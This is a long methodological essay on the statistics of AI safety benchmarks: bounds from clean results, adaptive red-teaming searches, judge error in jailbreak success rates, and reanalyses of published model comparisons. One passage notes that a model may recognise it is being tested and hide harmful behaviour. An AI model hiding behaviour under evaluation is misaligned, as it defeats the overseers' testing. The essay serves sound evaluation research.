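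Even benchmarks that measure harmful compliance can disagree about which model is safer. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, the safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank regardless of the prompts and scorer, but the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions.

### When a test finds no failures

Comparing two systems is harder than showing that one system's harm rate is low. A test on AdvBench's 520 prompts would probably not detect a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, but if a single system produces no harmful responses to those prompts, that is fairly strong evidence that its rate is below 1 percent.

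The calculation is short. If the true harm rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 .$$

For small rates $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

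This is the rule of three. The bound is 0.57 percent, or one in 174, for 520 prompts and 0.14 percent for 2,100 prompts. If a safeguard stopped all of the company's 300 prompts, the bound would be 1 percent. For a safeguard with no failures in 50 prompts, the rule gives 6 percent, while the earlier intervals reached about 7 percent. The earlier intervals are wider because they split the 5 percent error equally between the two sides, while the rule puts it all on one side.

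Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm. The same question applies to a judge that misses some harmful responses. If it catches only half of them and flags none on 520 prompts, the upper bound is 0.57 percent for the rate of harm it would catch and about 1.1 percent for the rate of actual harm.

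Related prompts also weaken the bound. Kaur notes that dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives only a rough correction here, and recommends modeling the dependence between prompts instead.

If two systems both give no harmful responses on AdvBench, each has a harmful response rate below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence, but one could still produce ten times as many harmful responses as the other.

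The same formula shows how often a system with a known harm rate would get a clean result by luck.

| Independent prompts | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 4.9% | 74.1% | 97.0% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | Under 0.1% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 10,000 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench will almost certainly catch a system that responds harmfully once in a hundred attempts, but a system that does so once in ten thousand attempts will pass 95 percent of the time. If attackers make a million such attempts, the second system will respond harmfully about 100 times. To keep a harmful system's chance of passing below 5 percent, a test needs 299 prompts if the system responds harmfully 1 percent of the time, 2,995 if the rate is 0.1 percent, and 29,956 if it is 0.01 percent.

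### How much a clean result should change beliefs

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Suppose the question is whether a system's harm rate is $p$ or half of that. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate:

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-np/2} .$$

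Multiplying the prior odds of the higher rate by $\Lambda$ gives the odds after the test. A $\Lambda$ of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a $\Lambda$ near 0 almost rules out the higher rate. The next table shows the results of applying Kaur's formulas to 520 prompts.

| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result at the higher rate | Chance at the lower rate | Likelihood ratio, no failures | Likelihood ratio, one failure |
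|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would, after seeing no failures, give the higher rate a probability of 7 percent in the first row, 44 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third. The ratio approaches 1 because rare harms are unlikely to appear in 520 prompts under either hypothesis. At a rate of 0.01 percent, the expected number of failures is 0.052, and halving it to 0.026 hardly changes the chance of seeing none. Even a system that never fails would be hard to distinguish from one that fails at 0.01 percent, since the ratio for 0.01 percent against zero is 0.95.

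In the last column of the first row, one failure is evidence for the *lower* rate, because the higher rate predicts about five failures. When harm is rare, a single failure favours the higher rate by a factor of nearly 2 and is far stronger evidence than a clean result. For 520 prompts, Kaur calculates that a single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13 percent.

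A clean AdvBench run is strong evidence that a harm is less common than one in a hundred, because it favours a rate of 0.01 percent over 1 percent by a factor of about 180. It provides very little evidence about whether a new model has halved a risk of one in ten thousand, because it barely distinguishes 0.01 percent from 0.005 percent.

For a clean result to reduce the odds of the higher rate tenfold, a test needs 458 prompts if that rate is 1 percent, 4,602 if it is 0.1 percent and 46,049 if it is 0.01 percent. Kaur assumes that no benchmark can exceed 100,000 independent prompts. A clean result on a benchmark of that size could not even halve the odds if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks, but doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare,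 because the true rates are largely unknown.

### Searches that carry more evidence per trial

This argument depends on each trial being a fixed prompt with a small chance of exposing the harm. A skilled attacker who adapts to the system's answers may have a much larger chance. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a search finds harm in an unsafe system and $q_0$ the probability that it finds harm in an acceptably safe one. If $n$ independent searches all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

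$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^{n} .$$

Kaur gives an invented example in which a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. One unsuccessful search then has a likelihood ratio, unsafe to safe, of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. A passive benchmark comparing harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need about 4,400 prompts, with no harms observed, to provide as much evidence.

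An attack success rate alone can't show how strong the evidence from a failed search is, because that also depends on how often the search succeeds against safe systems. If the search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe systems and 85 percent of safe ones, five failed searches have a ratio of 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failed search in the first example. If it succeeds equally often against both, a failed search provides no evidence about whether the system is safe.

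The trial here is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second independent trial means starting again with a different expert or random seed and no shared information. Suppose five independent campaigns of 100 messages each are run and none succeeds. The exact 95 percent upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is then 45 percent. Counting the messages as 500 trials would give a bound of 0.6 percent and make the system look far safer than the evidence supports.

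To estimate $q_1$, testers must measure how often the search finds the harm in a reference model known to be capable of producing it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. If the system under test recognises that it is being tested and hides the harmful behaviour, a search that worked on the reference model may miss it, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

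Some newer methods get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability of a harmful answer instead of recording one answer as safe or unsafe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. The share of requests that got at least one harmful answer ranged across the models from 0.3 to 16.6 percent with one answer per request, and from 17.9 to 99.5 percent with 10,000 answers per request.

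Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. The weights correct for the unsafe version's bias. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers, while 500 answers from the original model would contain no harm at all about 95 percent of the time. It requires access to the model's weights, so an outside tester can't use it on most commercial systems.

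Kaur says that the limit on benchmarks would change if an adaptive method needed fewer trials than the usual number, which is proportional to $1/p$. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this is possible. Its method breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common steps, so that the number of samples grows roughly with the logarithm of $1/p$, but it needs labelled examples of failures to learn from.

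Both methods estimate harm for a given set or distribution of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate harm for requests beyond the test in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability of harm for each test query and extrapolate from the ten highest. When they forecast misuse from 900 queries to 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The forecast assumes that the later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

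### Ten items in place of hundreds

Kaur finds benchmarks too small for rare harms, but other researchers find them larger than they need to be for what they already measure. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (UK AI Security Institute, August 2026), Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected the responses of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They analysed the responses with item response theory, a set of methods that psychologists developed for human examinations.

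The theory gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each item a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$. The probability that the model passes the item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}} .$$

Discrimination describes how sharply this probability rises with ability. An item's information about a model is $a^2P(1-P)$, which is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. If two items have the same discrimination, one that the model passes half the time carries about 25 times as much information as one it passes 99 percent of the time. An adaptive test picks the most informative item, updates its estimate of the model's ability after the response, and repeats.

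About ten items chosen in this way were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard (a test of needless refusals), with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. This cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent, and the resulting rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. The advantage over random selection shrank as the number of items increased, and with 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

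Ten items can be enough to place a new model among the others because the method also uses the other models' responses. Those responses show which items are hard and which ones separate cautious models from compliant ones. The method assumes that the same items are hard for the new model, which might not be true if its safeguard works in an unusual way.

Recovering a ranking of many varied models is also easier than deciding between two similar ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' fixed test of refusal strictness has 25 items and a typical error of 4.7 percentage points, larger than the 3-point gap between safeguards A and B. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, examined this problem on capability tests. With ten items, no method of selecting items could consistently rank two models correctly when their MMLU-Pro scores differed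 by 3.5 points. Comparing models with similar scores often took 250 items, and at that size random selection was competitive with the other methods.

The study also gives a reason not to average different benchmarks into one safety score. Models that did well on HarmBench usually also did well on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89) but tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. A model can improve on the first two by refusing more requests of every kind. Three underlying factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent of the variation in the models' abilities across the eight benchmarks.

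### Harms outside the benchmark

A short test that perfectly predicted the AdvBench score would still have AdvBench's limits. If it predicted zero failures in 520 prompts, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.57 percent, the same as after running the whole benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise note that a reduced test can reproduce a benchmark's score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

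Choosing items that best distinguish between models may even remove those most relevant to rare harms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues discarded items on which all the models had the same outcome, because such items can't help to rank them. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) did much the same when they chose fixed subsets of items in a parallel study of six benchmarks, *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. This is sensible for ranking, but a test meant to catch rare failures needs to keep items that every current model passes, because a future model may fail them.

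The larger problem is harm that no item in the benchmark could reveal. Suppose a share $w$ of the harmful attempts in real use are of kinds missing from the benchmark, and the benchmark represents the rest well. If $u$ is the upper bound for the kinds it covers, the bound for all attempts is

$$p \le (1-w)\,u + w,$$

because the system might fail on every attempt of the missing kinds. With $w$ at 5 percent and a clean result on 520 prompts, the bound is 5.5 percent. Ten times as many prompts of the same kinds would lower it only to about 5.1 percent. Cheaper testing doesn't change $w$, although a team could spend the money it saves on writing prompts of the missing kinds.

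Nobody knows how large $w$ is for the common benchmarks. Kaur compared the wording of prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But most of those users were not attempting attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

The prompts a benchmark misses can be about ordinary subjects. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to get around refusals. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst paraphrase. A benchmark with only the original wording would have missed the higher risk, no matter how many answers the testers collected.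 Kaur considers collecting real attacks a higher priority than enlarging existing benchmarks, and knows of no large public collection.

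## Published safety comparisons re-examined

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) compared o1, a model trained to reason about written safety rules before it answers, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reported that o1 "achieves a Pareto improvement on both under- and overrefusals", meaning o1 gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests.

The main figure showed results on two public benchmarks, StrongREJECT (313 harmful requests) and XSTest (250 safe prompts). Beyer and colleagues estimated the results for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by counting pixels on the figure, then applied the ordinary test.

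| Benchmark | Correct behaviour | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Giving no harmful answer | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| XSTest | Answering a harmless request | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

A claim of improvement on both benchmarks requires a significant result on each, but no correction for multiple testing. If o1 is no better on one benchmark, the claim can succeed only through a false positive on that benchmark, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The XSTest result is not significant, so Beyer and colleagues conclude that the public benchmarks alone don't establish the claim. They add that the findings as a whole remain sound because OpenAI also ran larger internal tests. Outside researchers can't repeat those tests because the datasets are not public.

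The error bars in OpenAI's figure could easily mislead a reader here. They extend one standard error to each side, which on XSTest is about 1.6 points for o1 and 2.0 for Claude. Bars of that length around the scores of 92.8 and 88.8 percent don't overlap, but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about −1 to +9 points.

### What pairing could add

On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused 18 prompts and Claude 28. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test such as McNemar's is a better choice than an unpaired one. It needs results for individual prompts, because the exact p-value depends on how many prompts both models wrongly refused.

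| Both refuse | Only o1 refuses | Only Claude refuses | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 28 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 16 | 26 | 0.16 |
| 12 | 6 | 16 | 0.052 |
| 13 | 5 | 15 | 0.041 |
| 18 | 0 | 10 | 0.002 |

If the two models' refusals were unrelated, both models would refuse about two of the same prompts. The result becomes significant if the other model also refused at least 13 of the 18 prompts that o1 refused. That much overlap is plausible, because some safe prompts look more harmful than others, but checking it requires a list of the prompts each model refused, not just the published totals.

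The StrongREJECT result doesn't depend on the overlap in the same way. Even if o1's 39 failures and Claude's 66 had no prompt in common, the exact test would give a p-value of about 0.01. This calculation treats the score as a count of prompts, but OpenAI labels it "Goodness@0.1" in its figure. If the score averages several attacks on each prompt, 39 and 66 are equivalents rather than actual counts of failures. The ordinary test is then conservative, if anything, because a score between 0 and 1 can't have a larger variance than a pass-or-fail outcome with the same average.

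### The same comparison with human labels

An automated judge produced the StrongREJECT scores. OpenAI's researchers also had people check the results. According to the human labels, o1 gave no harmful answer on 92 percent of the requests and Claude on 90 percent. Beyer and colleagues calculate a p-value of about 0.38 for this difference, assuming 313 prompts per model. The 95 percent interval runs from about −2.5 to +6.5 points, so o1 may still be safer by a worthwhile margin.

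The judge was too harsh on both models, underestimating Claude by 11.1 points and o1 by 4.5. That difference accounts for about three quarters of the 8.6-point gap in the judge's scores. A paired test probably wouldn't make the difference between the models significant. The human labels imply roughly 25 failures for o1 and 31 for Claude, and the exact test would give p < 0.05 only if nearly every request that got past o1 also got past Claude.

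### Judge error that differs between methods

Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula behind this kind of distortion. Let $\alpha$ be a system's true attack success rate, $c$ the share of its harmful responses that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of its harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags. The measured rate is, on average,

$$\mathrm{E}[\text{ASR}] = c\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha).$$

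Two equally safe systems can get different measured rates if $c$ or $f$ differs between them, even when the judge is equally accurate overall on both. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two systems both respond harmfully half the time, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. These figures imply that the judge catches 76 percent of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, compared with 90 and 30 percent for the second.

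More prompts make the false conclusion more likely, because the standard error shrinks while the expected gap stays at 14 points. With 100 prompts per system, the ordinary test would show a significant difference between these two equally safe systems about 52 percent of the time. With 300 prompts it would do so 93 percent of the time, and with 1,000 almost always.

When most responses are harmless, even a small difference in the judge's false alarm rates can distort the comparison. Suppose safeguards A and B both truly fail on 7 percent of prompts, and the judge catches 90 percent of the harmful responses from each. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of A's harmless responses and 0.75 percent of B's, the measured failure rates will average 10 percent for A and 7 percent for B, as the company observed.

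Safety methods are likely to cause such differences because they change how a system's responses read. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Beyer and colleagues cite similar evidence about circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Judges wrongly flag responses from models with this defence more often than responses from ordinary models, which makes the defence look worse than it is.

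Beyer and colleagues used two common judges to score the same 5,269,564 responses, which came from 25 models under ten attacks. StrongREJECT's judge defines success more strictly than HarmBench's and gave consistently lower success rates, but the size of the gap varied, with biases of up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points across models. At least one judge must have been wrong where the two disagreed, but they couldn't establish which without human labels.

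### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with people. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models, kept the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had flagged as harmful, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 harmful, or 22 percent. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless responses the wrong way round, but its description of the scores fits only this reading.)

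Four other judges then assessed a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's judge was right about 45 percent of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to unaltered requests, and about 58 percent of those from the larger of two Gemma models. On several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously with one another but disagreed with the human labels.

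*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that the same HarmBench judge's verdicts matched people's on 88.3 percent of 400 responses, a much more favourable result. JADES, the best of the paper's six judges, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched people's on 92.3 percent of the same 400 responses and 95.2 percent of a second set of 330, with false alarm rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent.

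Part of the disagreement comes from how the two studies chose their responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* kept only responses that had already triggered one judge, which excludes the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Its title therefore describes accuracy on difficult cases, and judges should be more accurate over a whole test. But selection can't be the full explanation, because Mu's second set also excludes refusals. The studies also used different models, attacks and definitions of harm. Mu's datasets may suit some judges better than others, since each comes from a paper that proposed one of the six judges, the first from the JADES paper.

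A judge with high accuracy can also make errors that matter for a success rate. On Mu's second set, the judge from JailbreakBench agreed with people 85.5 percent of the time. People judged only 73 of the 330 responses harmful, so a judge that never flagged anything would have scored 78 percent. Mu's figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge flagged about 85 responses, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 harmful ones. The two kinds of error partly cancelled, giving a success rate of 26 percent, compared with 22 percent from human labels. There is no reason to expect them to cancel equally for two safety methods.

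### Correcting the rate with a labelled subset

A team can correct a measured rate by having people label some of the responses from each method. One way is to label all the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags a share $q$ of the responses, and people find that a share $h_+$ of the flagged and $h_-$ of the unflagged responses are harmful, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\alpha = q\,h_+ + (1-q)\,h_-.$$

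Suppose the company does this for its two safeguards, with people reading a third of the unflagged responses.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 30 | 21 |
| Harmful among them | 21 | 18 |
| Unflagged responses | 270 | 279 |
| Random sample of these | 90 | 93 |
| Harmful in the sample | 1 | 2 |
| Estimate for all unflagged responses | 3 | 6 |
| Corrected failures | 24 (8%) | 24 (8%) |

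The 3-point advantage disappears in this invented case. The correction removes bias but adds chance error, because it is estimated from only one or two harmful responses in a sample of 90. This adds a standard error of about 1.4 points to the difference, which combined with the 1.5 points from the paired comparison gives a total of about 2 points. Labelling all 600 responses would avoid the extra error and is practical in a test this small. Sampling makes more sense when there are many thousands.

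*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the measured rate using only the first term of the formula, multiplying the rate by the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. The researchers labelled no unflagged responses because some attacks make up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail. For the two safeguards, this shortcut would give 7 and 6 percent, so B would appear safer because the shortcut ignores the harm the judge missed.

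Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check perhaps 100 responses for every new attack or defence. This would expose a judge that fails badly on a new defence, but 100 responses are too few to reveal the difference in false alarms that could explain the gap between A and B. In 100 harmless responses from each safeguard, the judge would make about four false alarms for A and one for B.

### When two success rates measure different things

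Correcting the judge addresses only part of the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared if comparing their estimands makes sense (conceptual coherence) and each measured rate is a valid measurement of its estimand (measurement validity).

Validity depends on the prompts as well as on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an evaluation by Chu and colleagues that used 160 prompts that supposedly violate AI companies' usage policies. Some asked for permitted content, such as an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80 percent in this category for two OpenAI models. If the ten prompts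 count equally, some of those successes must be answers to the two acceptable prompts.

Conceptual coherence can fail even with perfect prompts and a perfect judge, most often because the two rates allow different numbers of attempts. A single-try rate counts a prompt as a success if one answer is harmful. A best-of-many rate counts it if any of several answers is. When a prompt has probability $p$ of drawing a harmful answer on each independent try, the probability of at least one in $K$ tries is

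$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Suppose safeguard B never fails on 180 of the 300 prompts, fails 5 percent of the time on another 100, and fails 80 percent of the time on the last 20. One try per prompt gives an average of 21 failures, or 7 percent. More tries per prompt give very different rates for the same safeguard.

| Tries per prompt | Prompts with at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 10 | 20% |
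| 50 | 37% |
| 392 | 40% |

If one paper reported A's single-try rate of 10 percent and another reported B's best-of-50 rate of 37 percent, A would look far safer. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and an old one by three-year survival.

The last row of the table matches a published case. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89 percent for their attack method and 31 percent for an established one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first figure came from the best of 392 answers per prompt, chosen by a scoring model, while the second came from a single answer. A prompt that draws a harmful answer only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries.

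The number of tries can also account for most of an attack's apparent advantage over unaltered prompts. Chu and colleagues gave 17 attack methods about 50 tries per prompt but gave their baseline, the unaltered prompts, only one. On a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the baseline's success rate was 31 percent and the best method's was 88 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unaltered prompts 50 tries each at a high temperature and measured a rate of 83 percent. They used a different judge, so the remaining 5-point difference may mean little. A fair baseline needs as many tries as the methods it is compared with.

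Extra tries also give the judge more chances to wrongly flag an answer. If a system never gives a harmful answer and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its answers independently, a best-of-50 test will report harm on about 39 percent of prompts. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that made the most attempts had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after correction. Beyer and colleagues therefore want papers to report single-try and many-try results separately and to account for the judge's false alarms in the latter. Human checking removes the false alarms, but a confirmed best-of-many rate still estimates a different quantity from a single-try rate.

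### Four prompts or some number of answers

The same ambiguity can arise within a single result. According to Kaur, the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023, describes a test with 328 harmful prompts. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of them. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a rate of 1.2 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

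But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all. Kaur considers the share of *answers* that were worse than a refusal more relevant to deployment than the share of prompts, because users receive individual answers. The card doesn't include the count needed to calculate it. If one such answer was enough for a prompt to be counted, the four counted prompts could have produced between 4 and 20 of them, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of all answers. According to the card, about half the answers to one of the four prompts were worse than the refusal, which narrows the range only a little.

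Dividing 4 by 1,640 would mix a count of prompts with a count of answers and put the upper limit at about 0.6 percent, a fifth of the correct limit for prompts. Kaur asks developers to name the unit of analysis, report the numbers of failures and trials in that unit, and give the number of answers per prompt. Both rates can be useful, because a per-answer rate describes what happens when someone asks once, and a per-prompt rate with five tries describes what happens when someone asks again after a refusal.

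A claim about relative safety needs counts and a unit for both systems. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* (2023) gave neither when it stated that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal test. It describes the prompt set as large but doesn't link the figure to the 328 prompts in the model card. On a test of 328 prompts, halving the number of failures from eight to four would give p ≈ 0.24 in the ordinary unpaired test. Even if the four prompts the newer model failed were among the eight the older model failed, the exact paired test would give p = 0.125.

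## How papers and developers report what they could have detected

Few developers publish the counts readers would need to check a claim like the one about Claude 2. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one harm rate reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials. This is presumably the Claude 2 result of four failures in 328 prompts, since the Claude 2 model card is one of the nine documents. None of the documents reports how similar the results were within groups of related prompts or repeated answers, which readers would need to calculate the design effect.

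Kaur calls the review preliminary and is preparing the full audit separately. Nine documents are too few to estimate a rate for the whole industry, but Kaur's standard was low, because a team that publishes a percentage already has the count and the total behind it, and these are only the starting point for a confidence interval.

The evidence about research papers is older or less systematic. Most of the natural language processing papers that Card and colleagues examined in 2020 reported no significance test. Miller wrote in 2024 that the literature on evaluations had largely ignored other sciences' work on planning and analysing experiments. Neither source includes a count of current safety papers that report confidence intervals or statistical power.

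### Two papers with a power analysis

Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested fifteen computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a person's email, calendar and other applications, on the same 117 scenarios. Each scenario sets an ordinary task, such as messaging a colleague, and lists what the message must include and what it must leave out. On average, the agents leaked a forbidden item in 67.9 percent of the scenarios.

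The paper states that its main effects are larger than the minimum detectable differences "implied by these sample sizes". This wording suggests that Goel and Gurevych calculated these minimums from the number of scenarios they had, instead of choosing a difference first and collecting enough scenarios to detect it. An automated search generated the scenarios, and the number of each type depended on what the search produced.

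With 117 shared scenarios, the formula for paired outcomes gives a minimum detectable effect of about 8 percentage points if two agents disagree on a tenth of the scenarios, 11 points if they disagree on a fifth, and 16 points if they disagree on two fifths. The main effects are far larger. Among agents that usually completed the task, leakage differed by up to 84 points, and three simple countermeasures each reduced it by 33 to 36 points. But some agents ranked next to each other are almost tied. Gemini 3 Flash leaked in 93.2 percent of scenarios and Grok 4.3 in 91.5 percent, a difference of two scenarios. Even if the agents disagreed only on those two, McNemar's exact test would give p = 0.5.

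The 117 scenarios came from 28 handwritten seeds, about four per seed. The published intervals are about as wide as the formula for independent scenarios gives. If the differences between two agents had a correlation of 0.3 within a seed, the design effect would be about 2, and the smallest detectable difference would rise from 11 points to nearly 16.

Goel and Gurevych treat their results for the three types of scenario as descriptive because the types overlap. The small groups are another reason for caution. One type has only 18 scenarios. Two agents that disagree on a fifth of them disagree on about four, and the exact test cannot reach significance with fewer than six disagreements.

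They are also careful to describe some follow-up experiments on two or three agents as "non-significant contrasts rather than equivalences". They are less careful in the introduction, where they conclude from one of these experiments that the leaks come from the content the agent has to sort through rather than from how the screen displays it. That conclusion seems to require evidence that the display makes little difference, which a non-significant result does not provide.

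Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for features that influence a model's decisions without appearing as reasons in its written reasoning. For each candidate feature, their software writes two versions of the same job, loan or university application and compares the model's decisions with McNemar's test. It applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of candidates, uses O'Brien–Fleming thresholds for early checks, and drops a candidate once the estimated chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent. These rules are part of the algorithm, so nobody chooses when to stop after seeing a promising result. However, the sample size for the hiring test was set by the size of an existing dataset, which had 1,336 inputs.

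In one loan experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often over 2,500 applications, with p below one in a million. These figures imply that the decision changed in about 14 percent of the pairs. At that rate, the minimum detectable effect would be about 2.1 points for a single test and about 3.1 points for a test corrected for 50 candidates (an invented number). The smallest bias in the paper's hiring results is 2.7 points, partly because the design would probably miss a bias of 1 point.

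The paper marks a result "n.s." if it was not significant or if the software never proposed that feature for that model, so "n.s." is not evidence that the model is unbiased. For example, QwQ-32B has "n.s." in all four rows on whether it favours men in hiring, but two other rows show that it favours women by 3.1 and 3.7 points.

Arcuschin and colleagues also state that 67 percent of the biases they detected have 95 percent intervals that exclude zero. This is puzzling, because any difference that passes a corrected McNemar's test should have a paired interval that excludes zero. The intervals probably don't account for the pairing.

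### How to report "no difference"

To claim that two methods are equal, a team needs to run the equivalence test described earlier, with a margin it chose before seeing the results. A non-inferiority test checks only whether the new method is worse by more than the margin.

Safety teams often need a non-inferiority test, because a safeguard can prevent harm by refusing too much. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to measure both harm and needless refusals. Suppose the company wants to claim that safeguard B raises the rate of needless refusals by no more than 2 points compared with safeguard A. Let $\delta$ be the true increase, $\hat\delta$ the measured increase and $\Delta$ the margin of 2 points. The test starts from the assumption that $\delta \ge \Delta$ and rejects it at the 5 percent level if

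$$\hat\delta + 1.645\,SE < \Delta .$$

For equivalence, $\hat\delta - 1.645\,SE$ also has to be above $-\Delta$.

The next table shows two invented tests in which the company sends harmless prompts through both safeguards.

| | 250 harmless prompts | 1,000 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | 8 | 30 |
| Only A refuses | 2 | 10 |
| Only B refuses | 4 | 16 |
| Measured increase with B | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |
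| Standard error | 0.98 points | 0.51 points |
| Upper limit | 2.4 points | 1.4 points |
| McNemar's exact test of any difference | p = 0.69 | p = 0.33 |

Neither test finds a significant difference, but only the larger one supports the claim. After the smaller test, an increase of more than 2 points is still compatible with the data, even though its p-value of 0.69 might look more reassuring. (With few discordant prompts, a safer calculation uses the standard error that would apply if the true increase were exactly 2 points. For the larger test it gives p ≈ 0.008, so the conclusion holds.)

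If B truly causes no extra refusals and the safeguards disagree on 2.6 percent of prompts, about 400 harmless prompts give 80 percent power to show non-inferiority. If B truly raises the refusal rate by half a percentage point, the test needs about 700 prompts, because the true increase is closer to the margin. With 10,000 prompts and results in the same proportions as in the larger test, B's increase would be statistically significant and still well within the margin. A report could then correctly state that B refuses slightly more often and that the increase is too small to matter.

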